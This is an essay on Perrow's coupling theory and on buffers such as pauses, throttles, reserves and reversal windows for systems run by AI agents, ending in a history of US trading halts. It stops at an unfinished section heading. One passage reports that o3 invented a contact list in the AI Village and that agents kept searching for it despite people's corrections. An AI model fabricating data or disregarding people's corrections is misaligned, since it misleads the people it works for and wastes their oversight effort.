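# Loosening coupling in systems run by autonomous AI: trading halts, rate limits, reserves and reversal windows

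## What coupling is, and the choice between abandoning a system and redesigning it

In the study of accidents, coupling describes how strongly and quickly the parts of a system affect one another. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part soon forces changes in others, leaving little time or spare capacity to step in. In a loosely coupled system, the effect arrives late, weakened, or not at all. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea central to the study of industrial disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that tight coupling, combined with what he called interactive complexity, makes some accidents unavoidable however carefully people run the system. He wanted society to abandon the most dangerous of these systems, but thought engineers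 could redesign others so that failures spread less far, as he believed had already happened in air traffic control.

### A system accident

On 28 March 1979 two pumps stopped in the circuit that carried heat away from the Three Mile Island reactor, probably because about a cupful of water had leaked from a seal and triggered a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked their water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it, as it should have, but stuck open. The control-room light indicated that the relief valve was closed, because the light registered only the command to close.

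All four failures came within the first thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents* (Piccard, 2011), a summary of the book. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the coolant escaped. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made matters worse. Over half of the core melted.

Perrow pointed out in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, that three of the four failures had happened before and that the plant would have coped easily with any of them alone. The damage came from the combination. Perrow called this a system accident, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers could have predicted.

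Component failures are far more common than system accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described real accidents and the rest minor incidents, and that 5 to 10% of the accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. He wrote that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and the word "normal" in his title likewise means that such accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent.

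### Complexity and coupling

A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. According to Perrow, the signs are that unrelated parts sit close together, one component serves several others, controls feed back on each other, instruments give only indirect readings, and nobody fully understands some of the processes.

Designers often couple processes for efficiency. A heat exchanger that uses waste heat from one process to warm another saves fuel, but when it fails it upsets both processes at once, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. A small proportion of such interactions is enough to make a system dangerous. Piccard estimates that perhaps 90% of interactions in an accident-prone system are simple and predictable, compared with 99% in a safer one.

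For coupling, Perrow gave criteria that a designer can check one at a time:

| Criterion | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Steps cannot wait | Work can stand by and resume |
| Sequence | The order of steps is fixed | The order can change |
| Method | Only one way reaches the goal | Other ways exist |
| Spare resources | Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is available |
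| Buffers and substitutes | Only those that designers provided in advance | Also those that people find or improvise |

Many chemical reactions run at their own pace, and operators cannot pause them. A university, Perrow's favourite contrast, can find a substitute for an absent teacher, let students take many courses in a different order, and delay or retract a bad decision.

The last row of the table matters most for redesign. At Three Mile Island, the staff improvised with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. A tightly coupled system offers few such chances, so its buffers mostly have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Loosely coupled systems allow more improvisation, but Perrow noticed that their designers often rely on this and leave out even obvious safety devices.

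Perrow's chart treats coupling and interactive complexity as separate properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see what a crack will do but nobody can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Power grids, like dams, are tightly coupled and fairly predictable, while nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are both tightly coupled and complex. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the two properties are so separate. In their view, tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, since a tightly coupled part has strong links to many others. If they are right, loosening those links also makes the system less complex.

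Loose coupling also has a drawback, which Perrow described in an earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In September 1977, a relief valve of the same type as Three Mile Island's failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency water. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity, and the core was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that built the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo urging a warning to every plant with this equipment. The memo stalled in the firm's customer-service division, and the firm sent it out only after the 1979 accident. Each plant was tightly coupled inside, but the plants, the manufacturer and the regulator were only loosely connected to each other, so the warning did not get through in time. Perrow did not think that connecting them all tightly would help, because there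 would be too many signals for anyone to handle.

### The dilemma over control

A system that is both complex and tightly coupled also needs two conflicting kinds of control. Complexity favours decentralised control, because when failures interact in unforeseen ways, the people nearest to them have the best chance of working out what is happening and need the freedom to depart from the manual. Tight coupling favours centralised control, because events move fast and in a fixed order, one operator's action immediately changes another's task, and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Staff then have to carry out prepared responses at once and without debate.

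Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both. The Three Mile Island operators followed their procedures, which were wrong for the accident they were in. If they had been free to experiment, they might just as easily have made things worse. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would bring inefficiency.

A 2010 report on accident theories by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, lays out the argument in a way that shows why redesign would help. Of the four combinations of complexity and coupling, only high complexity with tight coupling demands contradictory forms of control. Loosening the coupling removes the need for instant central command, even if the system stays complex, and gives the people closest to the fault time to investigate it.

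### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

Perrow did not want to shut down every system prone to such accidents. Near the end of the book, he sorted technologies on a chart with two axes. One is net catastrophic potential, the combined harm a system could do through system accidents and component failures. The other is the cost of alternatives, what it would take to get the same benefits another way.

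Perrow would abandon technologies with a high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, namely nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would restrict those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, including some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

Perrow classed both chemical and nuclear plants as complex and tightly coupled, but he tolerated chemical plants because he expected their accidents to do less harm to bystanders and future generations, the groups he gave the most weight. He expected a chemical accident to kill hundreds of such people, and a nuclear accident possibly thousands or millions. In December 1984, about half a year after publication, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the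 count Perrow later used.

He did not class Bhopal as a system accident, because large, avoidable mistakes caused it. But it showed how uncertain the first axis is. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. The other conditions for a disaster, such as a nearby population with no warning, did not come together in any of them.

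The second axis is no better supported. Perrow called his own weighing "impressionistic", and a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* found his economics vague and superficial. He conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious disruption, but his answer that this might still be better than contaminating a populated area is a reasonable judgement, not an estimate of cost.

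Coupling affects a technology's position on the first axis of this chart because a failure that cannot spread does less harm, though the chart does not name coupling. Redesign can therefore change where a technology falls. Looser coupling might move it from the group to abandon to the group to restrict.

### Where redesign stands in the book

On the chart, redesign is part of both "restrict", where it takes considerable effort, and "tolerate and improve", where it takes modest effort, but it has no region of its own. Perrow gave it more prominence elsewhere in the book. In the opening pages he wrote that many production processes probably began as complex and tightly coupled, and that experience, better equipment and better procedures then made them less so. In the closing lines, which the internet research group CAIDA reprints under the title *normal accidents*, he put "redesign this, regardless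 of short-run costs" between abandoning and regulating as one of three responses to the warnings from catastrophes.

His later writing leaned further towards redesign. The encyclopedia article offers three courses for systems with extreme catastrophic potential: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them completely, with simpler interactions and looser coupling. He added that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become less so, and that nuclear plants might too in time. But in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, a later look back at his work, he still held that existing plants should close if nobody could modularise or decentralise them.

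SINTEF turned this into an order of preference. The options are to reduce the complexity, loosen the couplings, or else fit the organisation to whatever remains. A system with catastrophic potential should be discarded only if none of these is possible. This ordering is simpler than the argument in Perrow's book, but it leaves out the cost of alternatives. On Perrow's own chart, a dangerous technology with a cheap replacement should be abandoned even if it could be improved.

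Dulac and colleagues complain that the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, the addition of backup parts, which can itself make a system more complex. They argue that decoupling is often cheaper and more effective. Their criticism is too harsh as a description of the whole book, given the passages above, but Perrow did write more about which systems needed redesign than about how to redesign them.

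He came closest to explaining how to loosen coupling when he discussed air traffic control. He wrote that the system was more tightly coupled until it became technically feasible to enforce separation rules and narrow routes. Dulac and colleagues explain the mechanism. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and an aircraft passes from one to the next only through a controlled handover, so trouble in one sector has few ways to spread to another. Ample distance between aircraft provides slack, giving a controller who has made a mistake time to notice and correct it before two aircraft meet. The authorities also reserve different parts of the airspace for different kinds of flying, which reduces unplanned encounters and so reduces complexity as well as coupling.

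Researchers disagree about what the example proves. Those in a rival school, High Reliability Theory, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers and concluded that a well-run organisation can operate complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are safe because their designers had already loosened their coupling. Their reading fits the details better, but it leaves open how much of the safety came from the decoupling. Radar, aircraft and training improved over the same decades, and Perrow said only that the new rules decoupled the system "somewhat".

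### Five kinds of buffer

A buffer is anything that delays, absorbs, isolates or undoes the effect of one part of a system on another. Perrow mentions an old example, the gunpowder mills that the DuPont family built along the Brandywine river in Delaware. Each mill had thick masonry walls on three sides and a flimsy wall facing the water. The powder still exploded sometimes, but the blast went out over the river and the neighbouring mills survived.

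Five kinds follow from his criteria:

- A pause stops activity for a while, so that people can find out what is happening. Stock exchanges use trading halts for this, a practice that spread in the United States after the crashes of 1987 and 2010.
- A throttle lets activity continue but limits its rate, so that a fault does less damage before someone notices.
- A reserve is spare time, stock or capacity that absorbs a shock, such as power stations beyond those a grid expects to need.
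- Separation keeps trouble in one part from reaching the next, as the mill walls did and the sectors of the airspace do.
- Reversal cancels or undoes an action after the fact, as when a bank recalls a mistaken payment.

None of these measures requires anyone to predict the initial failure. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship. Designers do have to know how harm could spread, but that is a smaller task than listing every possible cause.

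AI agents have made this question pressing again. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions in the world without a person approving each one. When agents take over trading, payments or the running of computer networks, they remove the accidental buffer provided by the slowness of the people who used to do the work. A clerk who needed an hour to process a batch of payments also gave colleagues an hour to spot a mistake in it. Agents can also work in very large numbers, each reacting to the others, which multiplies the interactions nobody planned. Many of them run on the same few underlying models, so an input that misleads one agent may mislead thousands at once, in otherwise unconnected firms, and a replacement agent built on the same model may fail in the same way. Perrow's dilemma over control also becomes harder, because a supervisor at the top cannot keep up with the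 agents, while the agent closest to the fault may be the one failing.

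## Finding the tight couplings and choosing a buffer

An AI agent tightens some parts of a system more than others. A water company can wait until Monday to correct a mistake by the agent that answers its letters, but it may have only hours to correct one by the agent that runs its pumps. A designer therefore has to examine each function an agent controls separately. The designer also has to specify the harm, because the same pumps can leave a town without water or send it contaminated water, and those harms take different times to arrive.

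### Three estimates of time

The procedure starts with the time from error to harm, which engineers in the process industries call process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. With agents, the clock should start at the first wrong action, whether or not anything has broken. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although every part worked as specified. Its software treated a stray signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

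The designer then estimates how long it takes to detect the error, and how long it takes after that for an intervention to have its effect. Subtracting both from the time to harm gives the slack:

slack = time to harm − time to detect − time to intervene

If the result is negative, the harm happens before anyone can prevent it, and the function is tightly coupled however alert the staff are. A small positive result is not very reassuring either, since EEMUA notes that the response should be quick enough under worst-case conditions. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, though he regards the figure as a judgement about how cautious to be.

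Designers can easily overestimate how reliably errors will be caught when agents do the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that people who face a long queue of approvals start to approve by reflex. They suggest slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. Designers can't rely on the next agent in line to catch errors either. The report cites an experiment with a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

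The time to intervene needs a separate estimate, because noticing an error may not stop it. In mid-2025 several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from different companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in to stop it.

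### Stopping, undoing and sharing

Next, the designer asks whether the system has a safe stopped state, one in which it can wait without harm while people investigate. On US aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the order can only move the aircraft towards safety and because there is little other traffic. Aborting a landing at a busy airport can create a new danger, and some pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Some systems have no safe stopped state and need a way to keep running without the agent.

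The designer also asks whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long. Being able to undo an action effectively delays lasting harm. If a bank can recall a mistaken payment for a day, the loss becomes permanent only after that day. Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules clear low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones.

The last question is which dependencies the function shares with others. Two programs that use the same component are both exposed to its flaws, even if a failure cannot pass from one to the other. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of construction software, describes an industry in which many firms share vulnerable code but have only loose ties, so they are slow to organise a repair. For agents, the inventory should cover power, networks, sensors, login credentials and any underlying model that several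 agents share.

The answers point towards one or more of the five kinds of buffer:

| What the designer finds | Buffer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe, and trouble shows up quickly | Pause | Holds off the harm while people investigate |
| Stopping is costly, and damage grows with the number or size of actions | Throttle | Slows the damage, so more time passes before serious harm |
| The service must continue, and stock or spare capacity can stand in | Reserve | Lengthens the time to harm |
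| A link or a shared dependency could bring down several parts | Separation | Limits how much fails at once |
| The error shows only afterwards, but someone can still undo the action | Reversal | Postpones the lasting harm |

### A town's water tank

In a hypothetical town, an AI agent runs the pumps that fill a water tank. The full tank holds six hours of water at average demand. One night, while the tank is supplying the town, a faulty reading leads the agent to treat it as full and stop the pumps. Staff take an hour to notice and another two hours to reach the station and start the pumps by hand. The slack is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 hours.

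Now suppose the company has the same agent, pumps and staff but saves money by building a tank that holds only two hours of water. The slack becomes 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 hour, so the taps run dry an hour before the crew restarts the pumps.

Even the six-hour tank may not be enough. The response takes three hours, exactly half the time available, so it just misses the rule of thumb Dearden cites. If the pumps stop when the tank is half full and demand is one and a half times the average, the water lasts two hours and the slack is again minus one hour.

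The company can use the same sums to compare remedies for the smaller tank. A level alarm that cuts detection from an hour to five minutes would still leave the town five minutes short, because the journey to the station takes the full two hours. Remote controls that let an operator take over within half an hour would leave half an hour to spare. A throttle in the pump controller that stops the agent from cutting the flow below half of demand would leave one hour to spare, because the tank would empty at half the speed and last four hours.

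If the agent starts drawing from a polluted well, however, the crew should stop the pumps. The town can manage without them as long as the tank still holds clean water. A pause needs a safe stopped state, which the reserve provides here.

### Loop gain

The tank empties at a steady rate because nothing reacts to the falling level. In many systems, something reacts to a disturbance and makes it larger. Loop gain (k) is the amount of further change the system produces in reaction to one unit of change.

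Suppose, to take another invented case, that purchasing agents at many shops monitor the stock of one warehouse. The stock drops by 100 boxes, and the agents respond by ordering 80 extra. That lowers the stock by another 80, which triggers orders for 64 more, and so on. Here k is 0.8, and each unit of the initial drop leads to a total drop of

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the 1 is k times the whole series, so S = 1 + kS, which gives S = 1/(1 − k) when k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.8, the multiplier is 5, and the missing 100 boxes become 500. With k = 0.5, it is 2. If a designer halves k from 0.8 to 0.4, the multiplier falls to about 1.7 and the total drop shrinks by two-thirds. At k = 1 or more, the rounds never get smaller, and the drop continues until the warehouse is empty or someone intervenes.

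The formula is very sensitive when k is near 1. A k of 0.9 multiplies the disturbance by ten and a k of 0.95 by twenty, so a small error in estimating k can mean a large error in the estimated risk. The formula also leaves out speed. With k = 0.8, ten rounds of reaction produce about nine-tenths of the total. If the agents order once a day, the warehouse manager has over a week to notice, but if they order every second, the manager has ten seconds. A cap on extra orders lowers k, while a pause gives people time between rounds.

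In practice k is rarely constant and may rise as stock runs low. It is also hard to measure in advance. *SoK* (2026), a paper on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, lists among its research questions when AI systems amplify or dampen failures and which feedback loops exist.

### How safeguards can backfire

Every buffer adds a new part to the system, and critics object that new parts cause new accidents. Perrow noted that one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

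The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when US officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He argued that extra protection can cause shared failures, make people rely on each other to do the work, and encourage them to take more risks.

His example of a shared failure, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, assumes that 40% of aircraft engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine has a small chance p of failing on a flight, and the aircraft needs only one working engine to fly. A single-engine aircraft then crashes with probability p. With two engines the probability is about 0.8p, because either engine's failure may destroy the other, and separate failures of both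 are rare enough to ignore. With three engines it is about 1.2p, worse than with one. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

The other two effects depend on people knowing about the protection. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman suspects that NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down, crashed partly because it had more than 100 reviewers and each checked less carefully as a result. Sagan's example of added risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber seals in a critical rocket joint. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch in January 1986 changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had weakened both seals. Norman adds that when a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated employees disable it.

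How often safeguards backfire is much less certain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depended on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force then became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's model, and it never collapsed. No public data showed which version was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses in a simulation built on those hypotheses. Such a simulation can test their logic but not how common the effects are. Designers therefore have good reason to test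 each buffer, but little reason to expect most buffers to do more harm than good.

### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues agree that backup parts add complexity, can fail together and encourage risk-taking. But besides decoupling, engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one or remove unnecessary functions, which often makes the system simpler.

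In their view, accidents happen when a system fails to control how its parts interact, even if every part is reliable. Engineers should therefore state the constraints the system must never break, then design it to enforce them. One of their examples is a high-power source that must never be on while its access door is open. An interlock that cuts the power when the door opens enforces this without anyone having to foresee why the door might open.

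In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) likewise recommended dividing systems into units joined by monitored links. His objection applies most strongly to devices that engineers add to an otherwise unchanged design.

Leveson's method requires designers to know which constraints matter. This is harder with agents because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do. Constraints on the equipment avoid part of this problem. If the pump controller blocks any flow below half of demand, the limit holds no matter why the agent requests less.

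Leveson and her colleagues also criticise the concept of coupling. They write that Perrow never defined it precisely, while engineers distinguish coupling in time, control, data and structure. He also gave each industry a single position on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers favour very loose coupling. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

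They add that his chart does not match the accident record. He considered aircraft and nuclear weapons prone to system accidents, but they have had few accidents, while mining, which he did not consider prone to them, has had many. This point is weaker than the others because most accidents result from component failures, so total accident rates do not test his claim about system accidents. But the complaint about definitions is sound, and is a good reason to estimate times and dependencies for each function instead of labelling a whole industry as tightly coupled.

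### Simplicity and independence

Two tests for a buffer follow from this exchange. The first is simplicity. An operator should be able to say in a sentence or two what triggers the buffer and what it then does, and the action should move the system towards a safe state without disturbing anything else. A buffer that needs another system to manage it is suspect. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that backup parts usually need a mechanism to detect the failure and switch over. Designers cannot keep adding backups for that mechanism, because each would need a mechanism of its own, so the whole arrangement eventually depends on a single part.

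The second test is independence, which means that no single fault should disable both the agent and its buffer. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed this test on its first flight in 1996. Its main and backup guidance computers were identical, and their software produced a number too large for them to handle. Both shut down within milliseconds of each other, and the rocket broke apart. Downer also warns that a reserve part can fail unnoticed, so staff have to test a buffer regularly even if they never need it.

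In the invented town, a second AI agent that reads the same level sensor would fail the test of independence, because a wrong reading would probably mislead both agents. A simple float switch that starts the pumps whenever the water is low does better, because it needs neither the sensor nor the agent. But it may share their power supply, and during a power cut only the water already in the tank would help.

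The float switch also has a flaw that designers will see only if they consider both harms together. If the crew stops the pumps because the well is polluted, the level falls, the switch restarts the pumps, and contaminated water flows into the town. The crew needs a way to lock the switch off, but if someone forgets to release the lock, the tank is no longer protected against running empty. To find conflicts like this, Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults such as delayed responses and contradictory readings into the complete system, and measuring whether it contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

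## Writing the rules of a trading halt

A trading halt, also called a market circuit breaker, is a rule-based stop to trading in one security or in a whole market. US exchanges and regulators wrote most of their current rules after two crashes, in October 1987 and May 2010. In both crashes, large investors sold according to formulas, and the effects of their selling triggered more selling under those formulas.

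### October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 31% between the close of trading on 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It lost 22.6% on the Monday alone. President Reagan gave a task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady 60 days to explain why. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), better known as the Brady Commission, concluded that a large trade deficit and a tax proposal that threatened takeovers had started the fall, and attributed much of its speed to portfolio insurance.

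Portfolio insurance was a way for large investors to limit their losses. They followed a formula that required them to sell more as the market fell, usually by selling stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of shares. Their sales pushed futures below the price of the shares themselves. Traders called index arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold the expensive shares, which lowered share prices too. Some insurers also began to sell shares directly because futures had become so cheap, and one of them sold thirteen batches of almost $100 million each. As share prices fell, the formulas required further sales.

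The formulas required $20 to $30 billion of sales within a few days. The specialists, New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) dealers responsible for keeping prices orderly, had at most $3 billion to buy with at the start of Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers still had most of their selling to do, so they sold first.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, blamed portfolio insurance less. Its chairman, Ruder (1988), reported that its staff found that no single factor explained the crash. The SEC's figures partly support this. On the Monday of the crash, the mutual funds in its sample sold $2.2 billion of shares and the portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion, although the insurers sold another $4 billion in futures.

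The link between the stock and futures markets spread the fall, but the fall got worse when that link failed. After about 2 p.m. on the Monday, the NYSE's electronic order system became too slow for arbitrage. Without arbitrageurs' buying, futures prices dropped far below stock prices, and the low futures prices scared off potential share buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

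At 12:15 p.m. on the Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted futures trading, and the Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 of those points in the half hour after futures reopened. The halt had closed the portfolio insurers' main outlet for selling and removed the alarming futures price. This was a single episode on a chaotic day, and the lasting recovery came only later that afternoon, when large companies announced share buybacks.

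### Planned halts instead of accidental ones

The Brady Commission expected planned halts to give firms time to settle their debts and check who was solvent. Exchanges could use the same time to publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which might attract buyers who thought shares had become cheap. The commission also hoped that investors who knew trading could stop would be less likely to adopt strategies, such as portfolio insurance, that assumed they could sell any amount at any moment.

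Trading halts disrupt hedging and trap people who want to sell. The commission replied that a violent market stops anyway. In October 1987 order systems clogged, telephone lines jammed, some dealers stopped responding and exchanges improvised closures. The commission preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Perrow had made much the same point about industrial plants, arguing that the buffers in a tightly coupled system mostly have to be in place beforehand.

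A working group of federal regulators adopted the idea within months, as Gould (1988), a Treasury official, told Congress. The first rules, set in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*. The Dow was then at roughly 2,100, so these were falls of about 12% and 19%.

Thresholds fixed in points soon became too sensitive. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised them to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had more than tripled, and a fall of only about 7% closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year.

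### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, with investors already worried about European government debt, the Dow fell about 1,000 points below its previous close and then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes their findings in detail.

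By early afternoon, the waiting orders to buy E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, reportedly Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while the same company had once taken five hours over a sale of similar size.

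High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They were also trading heavily among themselves, which raised the volume. Because the fund's program responded to volume, it sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Futures fell about 3% in those minutes.

In the worst stretch, about fifteen seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Only $58 million of buy orders remained. At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

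Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves, and when these firms withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few traded at a penny and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The market-wide halt was never triggered. Its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have stopped trading.

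### The dispute over causes

CME objected to the attention on the fund's order, pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Waddell & Reed also denied that its trades had been disruptive, noting in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that the price had risen during part of the sale.

The comparison with daily volume is weak, because much of that volume consisted of traders passing contracts back and forth. From 2:32 to 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, and those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000. The fund had sold about 35,000 by then, more than the gap of about 30,000 between the two groups. Kyle and Obizhaeva found that the price fell somewhat further than their model of large trades predicted, and suggested that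 the sale was too fast.

The evidence against high-frequency traders is weaker. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual trades and found that these firms traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. But normal trading can still do harm when a program like the fund's reacts to volume.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and intending to cancel them. The CFTC's head of enforcement called him "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance, according to Huffington Post's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015). According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash and agreed with the 2010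 staff report in their paper *The Flash Crash* (2016). Menkveld and Yueshen, in a 2019 paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown of arbitrage between markets, which left the fund dependent on buyers in one market.

These explanations can all be partly true, which is why Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to Perrow's nuclear plants. The CME pause did not require anyone to know which was right. But if Menkveld and Yueshen are correct, halting only one market could make the problem worse, because it also interrupts arbitrage.

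### Market-wide halts today

The exchanges proposed tighter market-wide rules in 2011, in a filing that the Federal Register (2011) published. The rules still compare the S&P 500 with its close on the previous trading day, as NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains. If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's thresholds would be:

| Level | Fall | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
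| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes' halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes' halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | No more trading that day, whatever the time |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. If trading resumed after the first halt and the index recovered, then fell back through 5,580, trading would continue until the index reached 5,220. The thresholds also stay fixed during the day, so if the index first rose to 6,180, it would have to fall 9.7% from that peak before the first halt.

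### Limit Up-Limit Down

Market-wide rules do little for a single stock whose buyers have disappeared. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for stocks that moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. That rule responded to trades that had already happened. In May 2012 the SEC approved a pilot of its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which prevents trades at extreme prices.

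LULD sets a price band around a reference price, which is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price stays fixed for at least 30 seconds and changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. For large companies' shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for most of the day, according to NYSE (2015), and it doubles in the last 25 minutes. It used to double in the first 15 minutes too, but the exchanges have dropped that rule. Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band, and very cheap shares have wider ones.

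If a stock has a reference price of $100 and a 5% band, nobody may trade it below $95 or above $105. If buyers withdraw and sellers cut their offers until the lowest is $95, with no buyer willing to pay that much, the stock enters a limit state. Traders then have 15 seconds to buy the shares on offer at $95 or cancel the offers. If they do neither, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on all US venues, and the pause ends with an auction. The band blocks stray trades, and the SEC (2026) says the pause accommodates "more fundamental price moves".

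Because the band follows the price, LULD catches sudden price moves much better than gradual ones. If trades are evenly spread, the five-minute average lags a steadily falling price by about two and a half minutes. A stock falling 1% a minute would therefore stay inside a 5% band while losing about a quarter of its value in half an hour. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, a review by the body that runs the system, found no need to change the bands.

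### Trading at night

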